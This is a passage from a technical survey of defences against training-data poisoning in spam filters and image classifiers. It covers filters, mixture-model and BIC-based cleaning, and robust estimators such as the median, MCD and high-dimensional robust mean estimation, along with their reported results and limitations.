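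Filters differ greatly in how much computation they need. With five trials per candidate, RONI needs 50,000 extra fits to screen 10,000 emails, and Paudice and colleagues describe this kind of testing as hard to scale. RONI takes less computation with naive Bayes, because adding an email only means updating counts, but it must still classify the validation emails each time. Nearest-neighbour relabelling makes about 50 million comparisons if it checks every pair of 10,000 examples. A distance filter with fixed centres needs one pass through the data, and Sever retrains the model once per round.

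All of these filters can remove or relabel genuine examples, especially rare ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 legitimate emails are invoices in an unusual format, and only they contain the word "invoice". A filter that removes the 5 per cent furthest from the centre may discard all 30. With add-one smoothing, the word's estimated share in legitimate mail then drops from 3.1 to 0.1 per cent, which lowers the score of every future invoice by 3.4. That is twice the drop that the ten poisoned emails caused for "meeting", even though no attacker was involved. Relabelling the invoices as spam would be worse, because it would also raise the word's share in spam.

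In regression experiments by Diakonikolas and colleagues, most of the competing filters did worse than no filter because they removed mainly good data. A defender can check for this problem by fitting the classifier with and without the filter and comparing the errors on trusted examples, separately for each class and for any rare kind of input that matters. The lost invoices would barely affect overall accuracy because they are only 3 per cent of legitimate mail.

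## Separating poisoned examples with mixture models

Distance filters rely on a single class centre, which poisoned examples can shift. A mixture model avoids this weakness by describing a class with several distributions, so a group of similar poisoned examples can get its own distribution, which the defender can then discard. Miller and colleagues built a defence of this kind for naive Bayes spam filters, and Li and colleagues, including Miller, later extended the idea to any number of classes and any classifier.

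### Why one distribution absorbs the attack

Naive Bayes uses a single set of word probabilities for spam, averaged over every email labelled as spam. When the poisoned emails have the word frequencies of legitimate mail, the resulting probabilities describe neither the genuine spam nor the poisoned emails. Miller and colleagues attribute the attack's success mainly to this limitation of the model.

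Their remedy is to give the spam class two lists. The probability of an email labelled as spam becomes

P(x | spam) = a₁ × P₁(x) + a₂ × P₂(x)

where P₁ and P₂ are naive Bayes distributions with separate word probabilities, and the weights a₁ and a₂ add up to one. The formula has the same shape as the one Biggio and colleagues use to describe a poisoned class. If the fit succeeds, P₁ is the distribution of genuine spam, P₂ is that of the attack, and a₂ estimates the poisoned share of the spam class. The defender's difficulty is that nobody has marked which emails came from the attacker.

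### Fitting the two components

If the defender knew which emails were attacks, estimating both lists would be simple counting. If he knew both lists, Bayes' rule would tell him which emails were probably attacks. Expectation-maximisation (EM), the standard algorithm for fitting mixtures, starts with a guess at the lists and alternates between the two calculations:

1. For each email labelled as spam, calculate r = a₂P₂(x) / (a₁P₁(x) + a₂P₂(x)), the probability that it came from the attack component.
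2. Recount the words, crediting a fraction r of each email to the attack component and 1 − r to the spam component. Set a₂ to the average of r.

Each round raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it the same, and the algorithm stops when the changes become negligible.

A toy example shows how the mixture model separates genuine spam from attack emails. Suppose every email has ten words, each either a business word or a sales word. Genuine spam has two business words and legitimate mail has eight. The spam class contains 100 genuine spam emails and 100 attack emails that copy legitimate mail. The spam component is initialised from everything labelled as spam, so business words start at 50 per cent of its words. The attack component is initialised from legitimate mail, so they start at 80 per cent. The two components start with equal weights.

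In the first round, an attack email has an 87 per cent probability of belonging to the attack component, while a genuine spam email has a 0.2 per cent probability. The recount lowers the spam component's share of business words from 50 to 27 per cent. Because the components are now further apart, the probability for an attack email rises to 99.7 per cent in the second round, and the spam component's share falls to 20.2 per cent, close to the true figure of 20 per cent.

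Real emails are longer, which pushes r even closer to 0 or 1. If 200 words favour one component by an average of 0.1 each on the log scale, the total is 20, or odds of nearly 500 million to 1. The independence assumption exaggerates these odds, as it does ordinary naive Bayes scores, so an r close to 0 or 1 doesn't prove that the assignment is right.

EM finds a local optimum that depends on the starting point. Miller and colleagues initialize the attack component with the word probabilities of legitimate mail, because their attacker imitates legitimate mail. After fitting, the filter therefore discards the component that resembles legitimate mail and uses the other as its model of spam.

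The defence therefore needs clean legitimate mail but no trusted spam. This fits the threat model, in which the attacker can poison only the spam class. An attacker who could poison both classes would corrupt the legitimate mail that the defence uses as its reference for initialising and discarding the attack component.

The rule also fits only attacks whose emails resemble legitimate mail. The dictionary emails of Nelson and colleagues contain nearly every word once, and Graham-Cumming's emails each contain one random word. Neither kind resembles legitimate mail, so a component that starts from legitimate mail may not collect them, and discarding the component closest to legitimate mail may remove the wrong one.

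### One component or two

A mixture with two components always fits at least as well as a single distribution, even if nobody has attacked. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for the extra parameters. In the form that Li and colleagues use, it is

BIC = (number of parameters) × ½ log T − log-likelihood

where T is the number of training examples and a lower value is better. A defender fits the spam class both ways and keeps the version with the lower BIC. If one component wins, he trains the ordinary filter. Miller and colleagues report that BIC chose two components even when the attack was weak, so the defence switched itself on.

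A second component needs another probability for each of the 19,080 words in the experiment's dictionary. With 10,000 emails in the spam class, the formula's penalty is about 4.6 per parameter, or 88,000 in total. If the second component improves the log-likelihood by an average of 100 for each attack email, roughly 900 attack emails are needed to offset the penalty. Under these assumptions, a smaller attack would go undetected. That is tolerable against this attacker, since plain naive Bayes withstood thousands of his emails, but it would matter more against one who can do damage with a few hundred.

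A choice of two components is also weak evidence of an attack, because genuine spam comes in many kinds. When Li and colleagues later fitted mixtures to clean emails from the same corpus, BIC chose 18 components for spam and 21 for legitimate mail. Their mixture had fewer parameters per component, so the counts are not directly comparable. Still, a spam class made up of pharmacy advertisements and fake invoices could easily justify two components, and the defence would then discard the one fitted to the fake invoices, which look more like legitimate mail.

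### Results for retraining and for initial training

Miller and colleagues tested the defence against the same attacks that had defeated plain naive Bayes, using up to 100,000 attack emails. When the attack occurred during retraining, the defended filter's accuracy stayed at about 0.9 at every attack strength. The attack component captured nearly all of the attack and left the spam component almost unchanged.

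A simpler defence than retraining with a mixture model is to keep the old model, which works perfectly if all the new mail is poison. The mixture is useful only if the new mail also contains genuine spam from which the filter should learn, so a demanding test would mix the attack with a changing stream of real spam. Miller and colleagues leave such drift in the classes to future work. Drift is a real difficulty for the method because new spam that imitates office mail would look just like the attack and end up in the component that the filter discards.

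The evidence is weaker for initial training, where the poisoning is embedded. The toy example suggests one reason. In the largest attack, poison makes up 93 per cent of the spam class, so a spam component initialised from the whole class starts with a business-word share of 75.8 per cent, close to the attack component's 80 per cent. The first round lowers that share only to 73.4 per cent, whereas in the balanced case it fell from 50 to 27 per cent. EM may still separate the groups after many rounds, but with thousands of words and many genuine kinds of spam, it could more easily settle on some other division.

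### Mixtures for every class

In *A Scalable Mixture Model Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2020) modelled the training data with a mixture of many components and used hypothesis tests to decide which components, and which examples within them, are poisoned. They tested the method on the same spam corpus and on Amazon reviews. It cleans the training set before a classifier is trained, so it can be used with any type of classifier. However, it assumes that the attacker poisons only one of two classes and that the defender knows which, and in practice the defender may not know.

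The BIC defence, first posted in 2021, drops that assumption. In the longer 2024 journal version, *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues describe a defender who has only the training set and does not know whether an attack took place, which classes it affected or how large it was.

The method first fits a separate mixture to the examples of each label, using EM to estimate the parameters and BIC to choose the number of components. It then looks for components whose examples would fit better under another label's mixture. If someone has labelled 300 legitimate emails as spam, one or two components of the spam mixture will probably contain most of them, and the mixture for legitimate mail will give those emails a higher probability than the spam mixture does.

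For each component there are three options:

- Keep it as it is, which leaves the BIC unchanged.
- Revise it. Examples that some component of another class explains better move there, and the method refits the component to the examples that stay.
- Remove it. All its examples move to whichever remaining component, in any class, explains them best, and the model saves the cost of the component's parameters.

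Revising a component makes sense when it mixes clean and poisoned examples. If almost all of its examples are poisoned, removing the component is better, because too few examples would remain after the poisoned ones are moved out to justify a separate set of parameters, or even to estimate them.

At each step, the method tries every option for every component and makes the one change that lowers the total BIC the most. It then refits the affected components and repeats the search. When no change lowers the total BIC, it stops and deletes every training example whose best-fitting component belongs to a class other than the example's label. The defender then trains the classifier on the remaining examples.

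Every step lowers the BIC, so the procedure cannot repeat an earlier state, but it finds only a local optimum. Examples that look poisoned at one stage can return to their own class later. The procedure never restores a removed component, which Li and colleagues consider a weakness because removing a component with many genuine examples permanently loses information. They suggest reducing a suspect component's weight instead.

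For text, the mixture components are multinomial, the word-count form of naive Bayes. They form a parsimonious mixture, a design that Graham and Miller introduced in 2006, in which components share many of their parameters. Without this sharing, using BIC would result in far too few components for a dictionary of about 30,000 words. For images, the components are Gaussians with diagonal covariance matrices, so each one is a Gaussian naive Bayes model.

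### Results on the spam corpus

Li and colleagues drew 9,000 legitimate and 9,000 spam emails for training from the TREC 2005 corpus, of which 8,651 and 8,835 respectively remained after preprocessing. They tested on 3,000 of each. To poison the training set, they added more real emails with the wrong label. In the largest attack on a single class, they added 6,000 legitimate emails labelled as spam, which made up about 40 per cent of the spam class and 26 per cent of the training set.

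A linear support vector machine trained on the clean data had an accuracy of 0.95. The attack reduced this to 0.75, and the defence raised it to 0.93. The accuracy of logistic regression fell from 0.96 to 0.75, then rose to 0.94. The attack had less effect on a recurrent neural network, whose accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.80 and rose to 0.94 with the defence.

The defence found 89 per cent of the poisoned emails and deleted 6.5 per cent of the genuine ones. This left about 680 of the 6,000 poisoned emails in the training set and removed about 1,140 genuine emails. The defence revised 18 components and removed 15, and most of these components held both kinds of email.

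Poison in both classes was harder to undo. With 4,000 poisoned emails in the legitimate class and 2,000 in the spam class, the support vector machine recovered only from 0.71 to 0.87, and the share of genuine emails deleted rose to 11 per cent. When both classes are poisoned, each class's mixture partly models the other class, so comparing the mixtures is a less reliable way to tell which label is right.

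Nearest-neighbour relabelling did much worse against the attack with 6,000 emails in the spam class. It found 58 per cent of the poison, marked 21 per cent of the genuine emails as poison, and left the support vector machine at 0.78. When the poison was spread over both classes, it found slightly more of the poison than the mixture defence did in five of six tests, but it marked more genuine mail as poison in all six and gave lower accuracy.

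The 2020 method failed in the large one-class attack, with an accuracy of 0.57. Li and colleagues did not specify which class was clean, and applied the method to each class in turn, starting with the legitimate one. It therefore used the poisoned spam class as its reference and deleted 39 per cent of the legitimate emails. The test violated the method's assumptions, but it shows what happens when a defender guesses wrong about which class is poisoned.

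### Results on newsgroups and images

The other main tests used five classes from each of four datasets: 20 Newsgroups (online posts), MNIST (handwritten digits), and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (colour photographs). In the strongest standard attack, the poisoned examples came from all five classes and had random wrong labels. They made up 21 per cent of the training set for 20 Newsgroups, 29 per cent for MNIST and 17 per cent for CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy, and the last two columns refer to the mixture defence.

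| Data and classifier | Clean | Poisoned | Mixture defence | Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | Poison found | Genuine examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, support vector machine | 91.7% | 52.8% | 87.4% | 73.9% | 77.6% | 1.6% |
| MNIST, support vector machine | 96.2% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 86.3% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 67.5% | 92.9% | 16.3% |

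On MNIST, nearest neighbours were slightly better, finding 98 per cent of the poison and losing only 2 per cent of the genuine digits. Li and colleagues object that earlier work had tuned the setting k = 10 on clean data. With k = 3, accuracy was 84.6 per cent. The objection is fair, although a defender without any clean data could also have reasoned that heavy poisoning calls for a larger k.

The features explain most of the mixture defence's large lead over nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10. Raw photographs cluster badly, so both defences used the 512 numbers in the last hidden layer of a network trained on the poisoned labels. When Li and colleagues replaced these features with ones from a network trained without labels, nearest neighbours reached 86.5 per cent under the same attack and the mixture defence 85.9. At weaker attack strengths the mixture defence led by between half a point and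 two points. Good features thus mattered more than the choice of defence, but they required training an extra network.

As the last column shows, the defence deleted about 3,250 genuine CIFAR-10 images to remove about 3,720 poisoned ones. Accuracy held up because nearly 17,000 genuine images remained. On a small dataset, or for a rare type of image, a loss on that scale would reduce accuracy more.

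More classes made the problem harder. On all twenty newsgroups, with every class poisoned, the support vector machine's accuracy fell from 76 to 39 per cent, and the defence restored it to 63. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, the strongest attack lowered accuracy by 9.1 points; the defence recovered 1.6 points and nearest neighbours only 0.4.

Computation time was rarely an obstacle for the mixture defence, which cleaned each of the five main datasets in one to thirteen minutes on a desktop computer. The nearest-neighbour method was faster on all five, and on the newsgroups it took 3 seconds, compared with nearly 13 minutes for the mixture defence. For images, the mixture defence took less time than training the network once.

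### Genuine emails deleted when there was no attack

Li and colleagues report that, with no poison in the spam corpus, their defence wrongly identified 789 genuine emails as poisoned. They also give a false-positive rate of 0.0177 for the same case, which would be about 310 of the 17,486 genuine training emails, whereas 789 would be a rate of 0.045. The two figures are inconsistent if the rate covers the whole training set, and dividing 789 by the size of a single class widens the gap. The rate is best treated as somewhere between 2 and 5 per cent.

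They defend these deletions by arguing that the emails fit both classes. A support vector machine trained without the emails classified only 59 per cent of them correctly, which supports the claim, and the accuracy of all three classifiers rose slightly after the deletion. They add that the emails had similar likelihoods under both classes, with an average log-likelihood of −880 for legitimate mail and −853 for spam. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a difference of 27 in a naive Bayes score means odds of about 500 billion to 1, so on average the model strongly favoured spam.

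Another explanation is that some of the corpus's own labels are wrong or arbitrary. The labels depend on the relationship between sender and receiver, so two nearly identical advertisements can be labeled differently if the receiver asked for only one of them. Deleting such emails may help a classifier, but it will then learn less about the mail that people find hardest to sort.

The defence also includes a formal test for an attack, which classifies the training set as poisoned if the defence reassigns even one example to another class. This test raised false alarms on the clean versions of four of the five main datasets, all except STL-10. The defence's output is useful as a list of suspect examples, but it does not reliably show whether an attack occurred.

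### Small groups and distant clusters

The BIC formula implies that genuine images in small components are most at risk of being deleted. For CIFAR-10, a Gaussian component has 512 means and 512 variances, so with 24,000 training images, removing one lowers the BIC by about 5,200. Leaving aside the effects of refitting, the model will therefore remove a component of 50 images even if each image's log-likelihood falls by as much as 100, which is a very large drop for one image. If the next-best component belongs to another class, the method deletes the images as poison. A component of 2,000 images is much safer, because the same reduction in BIC comes to only 2.6 per image.

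The mixture therefore treats a small genuine subgroup that resembles another class like a small batch of mislabelled examples. Receipts from online shops might be such a group in legitimate mail, since they share much of their vocabulary with advertising. Unlike a distance filter, the mixture does not delete a group merely for being unusual, but it is biased towards deleting small groups that could plausibly belong to another class.

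By contrast, the method keeps poison that resembles no class. In the earlier LDA example, two classes have means of 0 and 4, and the attacker puts 53 examples labelled as the first class near 40. A mixture fitted to that class gives them their own component. Removing the component would lower the BIC by about 8 units, but moving its examples to the class around 4 would raise it by roughly 650 units per example. The method therefore keeps the component and deletes nothing. LDA trained on this supposedly clean set would misplace its boundary as badly as before.

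This follows from defining poison as examples that fit another class better. The main experiments of Li and colleagues did not test it, because their poison was real data with wrong labels. A simple distance filter would catch the cluster at 40, so each kind of filter catches some poison that the other misses. A defender could instead classify with the mixtures themselves, since the component at 40 does not shift the component at 0.

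### An attacker who knows about the defence

The threat model assumes the attacker does not know about the defence. This assumption favours the defence, since the distance filters in the previous section failed once Koh and colleagues designed poison to pass them. The 2024 version adds a test with a better-informed attacker. On the five newsgroups, Li and colleagues flipped the labels of the 100 training examples in each class that lay closest to a support vector machine's boundary. Such examples fit several classes almost equally well, so a wrong label is harder to notice.

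The defence found 68 per cent of these chosen flips and 87 per cent of random ones. After cleaning, accuracy was about 90 per cent in both cases. Before cleaning, the chosen flips did less damage overall, leaving accuracy at 79 per cent rather than 73 per cent. But they did more damage on the fifth of the test examples nearest the boundary, where accuracy was 62 per cent before cleaning and 82 per cent after, compared with 69 and 85 per cent for random flips.

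Evading the defence therefore limits the damage an attacker can do, because a mislabelled example that fits two classes has little effect on the classifier. But the attacker in this test was only partly informed, and chose examples with a support vector machine instead of fitting the defender's mixture and selecting the most damaging label flips that it would leave in place. Until that attack is tested, it is unclear how robust the mixture defence is to a determined attacker.

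Li and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, in which invisible changes to the images make a network assign chosen test images to a target class. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 93 per cent of the manipulated test images. Cleaning gave limited protection, reducing the success rate to 46 per cent and lowering ordinary accuracy by one percentage point. Nearest neighbours reduced the success rate to 61 per cent.

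### What the cleaned data would do for a generative classifier

Miller and colleagues repaired a naive Bayes filter, which is a generative classifier. The 2024 study tested only discriminative classifiers after cleaning (support vector machines, logistic regression and neural networks), so it reports no accuracy for a generative classifier trained on the cleaned set.

The weighted average gives an estimate of the effect on naive Bayes. In the small filter, the word "meeting" appears in 40 per cent of legitimate emails and 2 per cent of spam, for a log ratio of 3.00. When 40 per cent of the spam class consists of mislabelled legitimate mail, the spam share rises to 17 per cent and the log ratio falls to 0.83. After cleaning, the 680 remaining poisoned emails make up between 7 and 8 per cent of the spam class. If they are typical of legitimate mail, the word's spam share is about 4.9 per cent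 and its log ratio 2.1, so cleaning reverses more than half of the drop. They are probably not typical, because cleaning missed them for looking more like spam than the poisoned emails it removed. They should therefore contain "meeting" less often, and the true loss should be smaller.

The mixtures that remain at the end of the defence, combined with class priors, form a generative classifier that can label new examples by Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues use the mixtures only to decide which examples to delete. Classifying with them directly would use the several components per class, which a plain naive Bayes filter fitted to the cleaned data would average together. But the result would also depend more heavily on Li and colleagues' distributional assumptions, which they acknowledge may not hold.

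### Related methods from 2026

Mixture models are also used to look for accidental labelling errors. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) looks for them in medical images from swallowed cameras. It fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the training losses, which measure how badly a network fits each image's label. The component with the lowest average loss represents correctly labelled images, the middle one correctly labelled images that are hard to learn, and the highest one wrongly labelled images.

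Modelling one number per image is far easier than modelling the images, and the third component is meant to protect genuine difficult cases. The method is less useful against an attacker, who can choose poison that a network learns easily or that falls among the difficult cases. The clean-label attack above, for example, uses images whose labels look right.

*SAGE* (2026) requires an expert to inspect a small number of training examples and mark each one as clean or poisoned. It then classifies the rest by their similarity to these, using features from a network trained on separate data. In tests against seven clean-label attacks, even a handful of verified poisoned examples helped substantially.

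The same kind of inspection could distinguish a poisoned component from a genuine subgroup, which the BIC defence cannot do. In the attack with 6,000 emails in the spam class, the defence changed 33 components. Reading ten of the reassigned emails from each would mean checking 330 emails instead of more than 6,000, and anyone who opened a few emails from a group of shop receipts would easily recognise what they were.

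## Fitting with estimators that resist bad examples

Filters and mixture models separate suspected poison from genuine examples, and both can delete genuine examples by mistake. A defender can instead keep the whole training set and replace the usual averages and covariances with estimates that a minority of bad examples cannot move far. Some of these estimators ignore extreme examples internally, but they are judged by how close the final estimate is to the true value, regardless of which examples they used.

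### Medians, trimmed means and the breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of examples an attacker must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, one example is enough, so the breakdown point is practically zero. For the median, it is about 50 per cent. LDA estimates each class mean from that class's examples alone, so the breakdown point applies to the poisoned share of that class.

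In the earlier Gaussian example, the classes have means of 0 and 4 and unit variance, and 5 per cent of the examples labelled as the first class sit at 40. These poisoned examples move the first class's median only from 0 to 0.07. With equal priors, fitting with the median moves the boundary from 2 to 2.03, whereas fitting with the mean moved it to 3. The second class's error is 2.5 per cent with the median. Moving the poison to 2,000 does not change the boundary fitted with the median, because the median depends only on how many examples lie on each side of it.

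LDA also needs a variance, and the poison had raised the first class's variance to about 77. A robust alternative is to estimate the variance from the interquartile range, the distance between the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. For a Gaussian, this range equals 1.35 standard deviations, and the poison widens it only enough to give a variance of 1.14. With priors taken from the counts, the boundary is 2.05, instead of about 4 with ordinary estimates.

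An estimate can be inaccurate even when the share of poisoned data is below the estimator's breakdown point. If the attacker places 40 per cent of the class at the value 40, the median moves to 0.97, and with 49 per cent there it moves to 2.06. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) shows with a simple construction that no estimator can avoid all of the damage. An attacker who controls 5 per cent of the data can make a Gaussian with mean 0 and another with mean 0.13 produce the same poisoned distribution. Any estimate is then wrong by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases, which is as far as the median moved in the earlier example.

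A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest values and averages the rest. Trimming 5 per cent from each end of the poisoned class removes all the poison and some genuine low values, and gives a mean of 0.11. Trimming only 4 per cent leaves a fifth of the poison and raises the mean to 0.53. The defender therefore has to trim at least as much as the attacker can add. The median doesn't require choosing how much to trim, but on a clean Gaussian class it needs about 57 per cent more examples than the mean for the same precision.

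### The minimum covariance determinant

With several features, an example can be ordinary on each one and still be an outlier, such as a tall person with a low weight. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator uses all the features together. It searches for the half of a class's examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning those that fill the most compact ellipsoid, and takes the mean and covariance of that half.

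Finding the best half exactly is computationally intractable. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, use a standard approximate search:

1. Choose half of the class at random, and calculate its mean and covariance.
2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance of every example in the class from that mean, using that covariance.
3. Keep the nearest half and recalculate the mean and covariance.
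4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the determinant stops falling.

For LDA, they run the search on each class and average the resulting covariance matrices, weighting each by the number of examples the search kept. Quadratic discriminant analysis would keep the matrices separate.

With N examples and d features, the breakdown point is (N − d + 1)/2, rounded down, then divided by N. It is close to 50 per cent when examples far outnumber features. For a class with 500 examples and 400 features, it is only 10 per cent.

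The most compact half of a class varies less than the whole class. For a clean Gaussian with one feature, that half has 0.14 times the variance of the whole. If every class's covariance estimate shrinks by the same factor and the priors are equal, the LDA boundary does not move. If the priors are unequal, the defender has to scale the covariance back up, or LDA will give the priors too little influence.

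The table compares three estimates of the first class's mean, which should be 0. The MCD column assumes an exact search.

| Poison in the first class | Mean | Median | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% at 40 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 5% at 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 30% at 3 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 40% at 3 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 2.70 |

MCD works very well against poison that is distant or moderately numerous. It does badly in the second row because the poison lies among the genuine examples. The poison there makes up a tenth of the half of the data that MCD keeps, and it shifts that half towards itself. The harm is still small, since the boundary moves only to 2.11.

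The problem is more serious in the last row, where the poisoned examples are all at one point. A half made of them and their nearest genuine neighbours has a variance of 0.40, while the most compact genuine half has 0.49. MCD therefore selects the half containing the poisoned examples, although they are a minority. The boundary moves to 3.35 and the second class's error rises to 26 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary mean. This is consistent with MCD's breakdown point, because the estimate is still finite. The approximate search would do better here, because from a typical random half it settles on the genuine group, while a thorough search from many starting points finds the half containing the poison.

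### Robust discriminant analysis under random noise

Robust discriminant analysis long predates the current interest in poisoning. Houdouin, Jonckheere and Pascal (2023), in *FEMDA*, trace it from a 1978 proposal by Randles through several estimators with higher breakdown points to a 2004 study of MCD by Hubert and Van Driessen. Randles used M-estimators, which give each example a weight that depends on its distance from the centre, then alternately recalculate the centre and the weights.

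FEMDA resists bad examples by letting each example have its own scale, so a distant example can belong to a class without implying that the whole class is spread out. Each example's weight is one over its squared Mahalanobis distance, capped at 0.5 to keep examples very close to the centre from dominating the fit. An example 40 standard deviations away gets a weight of 1/1,600. Its pull on the mean is its weight times its distance, or 1/40, and moving it further away reduces that pull. To classify an input, FEMDA compares the classes by the logarithm of the input's squared distance from each class, plus a term for the size of that class's covariance matrix.

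Houdouin and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 simulated points in three classes with ten features. They replaced up to 35 per cent of the training points with random ones. The text describes these as uniform over the box that contains the training data, although the figure captions call the noise Gaussian. The losses at 35 per cent were:

| Method | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary quadratic discriminant analysis | fell to slightly above chance |
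| Quadratic discriminant analysis with a standard M-estimator | lost 15% |
| FEMDA, and a version based on Student's t-distribution | lost about 5% |
| Support vector machine, nearest neighbours and random forest | lost 8% on average |

The noise consisted of random points in a ten-dimensional box, not points chosen by an attacker. Most of them lie far from every class and in all directions, which suits methods that give distant points less weight. Houdouin and colleagues note that FEMDA uses M-estimators, which have low breakdown points when there are many features. FEMDA's small loss at 35 per cent noise is therefore evidence that it resists scattered errors, but not that it would resist an attacker who put the same number of points in one place.

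On four real datasets, FEMDA also had the smallest losses overall, but the comparison measured speed as well as robustness. Houdouin and colleagues cut each method's training set until its training time was at most 30 times that of the fastest method. For the version based on the t-distribution, this meant leaving out more than 99 per cent of the data on one dataset.

### Why many features make medians weaker

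The obvious way to extend the median is to take it separately for each feature, but the small errors in these medians add up. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) note in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that with d features and a poisoned share ε, the total error can reach about ε√d.

Suppose the two classes from the example have 10,000 features, of which only the first separates them, and the attacker gives 5 per cent of the first class a value of 40 on every feature. Each of the 10,000 medians moves by 0.066, so the estimated centre is 6.6 away from the true one, farther than the second class's centre, which is 4 away. An LDA classifier with equal priors and the correct covariance would then assign 96 per cent of the first class to the second. With 100 features, the centre would move by 0.66 and the error rate would hardly change.

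Lai and colleagues prove that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples, has the same √d problem. The Tukey median, another extension of the median, avoids this problem, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently in high dimensions.

### Looking for directions with too much variance

In 2016, two groups found efficient methods that use the fact that poison cannot move a mean far without noticeably changing the covariance. If poisoned examples make up 5 per cent of a class and move its mean by 1, they must lie an average of 20 from the clean mean in the direction of the shift. This adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 20² = 19 to a variance that should be 1. To move the mean by 0.1, they need only lie 2 away, which adds 0.19. Large shifts are therefore easy to detect by checking the variance in the right direction, and only small shifts go unnoticed.

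In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) describe the filter as a loop. Each pass finds the direction in which the data vary too much, finds a distance along it beyond which there are more examples than the assumed distribution allows, and removes the examples past that point. When no direction has excess variance, the filter returns the ordinary mean. Sever, described earlier, applies the same idea to gradients.

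Lai and colleagues observe that an attacker can hide the direction of the shift by placing a few points far from the mean, on both sides, in another direction, which then has the largest variance. Their algorithm first reduces the influence of distant points, then splits the space into the half of the directions with the most variance and the half with the least. Any large shift must lie mostly in the high-variance half, so the ordinary mean is reliable in the low-variance half. The algorithm repeats the split within the high-variance half until one direction is left, where it takes the median.

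The next table gives the error in the estimated mean, omitting constant factors and the error from limited data. The last column shows the rough size of this error for 5 per cent poison, 10,000 features and unit variance; the true values depend on the omitted constants.

| Estimate | Assumption about the genuine examples | Error | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each feature | Gaussian, identity covariance | ε√d | 5 |
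| Lai and colleagues | Gaussian, equal variance in all directions | ε√(log d) | 0.15 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017 | tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, identity covariance | ε√(log 1/ε) | 0.09 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017 | variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.22 |
| Best possible for any method | Gaussian | ε | 0.05 |

Lai and colleagues also treat distributions with bounded fourth moments, which limits how heavy the tails are. When the variance is equal in all directions, their error is of order ε^¾ √(log d). They show that ε^¾ is the best possible order under that assumption. For a Gaussian with an unknown and uneven covariance, their basic guarantee weakens to √ε √(log d) times the largest standard deviation.

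These theorems hold against strong attackers. Lai and colleagues let the adversary choose each poisoned point freely, and Diakonikolas and colleagues let the adversary inspect the sample and overwrite genuine examples. Both results require the poisoned share to stay below a constant that the theorems don't specify.

The main drawback is the amount of data needed. The estimator in the third row needs on the order of d/ε² examples, or 4 million for 10,000 features and 5 per cent poison, ignoring logarithmic factors. Estimating a covariance matrix takes about d²/ε² examples, which is already 4 million for 100 features at the same poison rate. A defender with a few thousand emails and a large vocabulary has far fewer examples than the theorems require.

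The constants matter too. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a direct implementation of their earlier algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios. They got good results by tuning the removal threshold on the data. In simulations with hundreds of features, the tuned filter's error was almost the same as the error from sampling alone, while the error of older methods grew with the number of features.

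### From estimation error to classification error

Total variation distance links the error in an estimated mean to the rate of misclassification. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. If the priors are correct and each fitted class-conditional distribution is within t of the true one, the classifier's overall error is at most 2t above the best possible. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2016 that, for a Gaussian with identity covariance, this distance is at most the error in the mean divided by √2.

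This bound can be very loose. An error of 0.09 in the first class's mean gives a distance of at most 0.064. If the classes are equally common and the second class is estimated exactly, the bound would then allow about 6 extra points of error. In the example with means of 0 and 4, the boundary would move by less than 0.05, and the average error would rise by only about 0.01 points.

The bound also covers only the average error over all inputs. If a class makes up 1 per cent of the data, an extra percentage point of overall error could mean that the classifier misclassifies every example in it. An attacker who wants one particular email blocked may succeed without noticeably changing the average.

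The distance must also account for each feature's spread. An error of 0.1 is minor for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but it is ten standard deviations for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.01. LDA gives such a low-variance feature a large weight, so the error can put the boundary in entirely the wrong place. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that, for this reason, the guarantees of Lai and colleagues do not directly bound total variation distance when the covariance is unknown. Their own 2016 algorithm does bound it, at order ε(log 1/ε)^{3/2} for any Gaussian.

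### Robust LDA on a neural network's features

Lee and colleagues built what they call a Robust Generative classifier. They train an ordinary neural network on noisy labels, discard its final softmax layer, and fit LDA by MCD to the features from the layer before it. A stronger version combines LDA classifiers from several layers, weighted by their performance on 1,000 validation images that also have noisy labels. They do not retrain the network, so its features still reflect the wrong labels.

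The table shows test accuracy on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 for two network designs. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine classes.

| Network and share of wrong labels | Softmax | LDA, ordinary estimates | LDA with MCD | LDA with MCD, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, none | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| DenseNet, 40% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| DenseNet, 60% | 55.4% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 75.5% |
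| ResNet, 40% | 62.0% | 65.9% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| ResNet, 60% | 40.0% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 54.6% |

On a single layer, MCD accounts for only part of the gain. With ResNet and 40 per cent wrong labels, replacing the softmax with ordinary LDA adds 3.9 points and MCD adds another 2.1. MCD matters more when several layers are combined, where ordinary estimates reach only 68.6 per cent in the same test.

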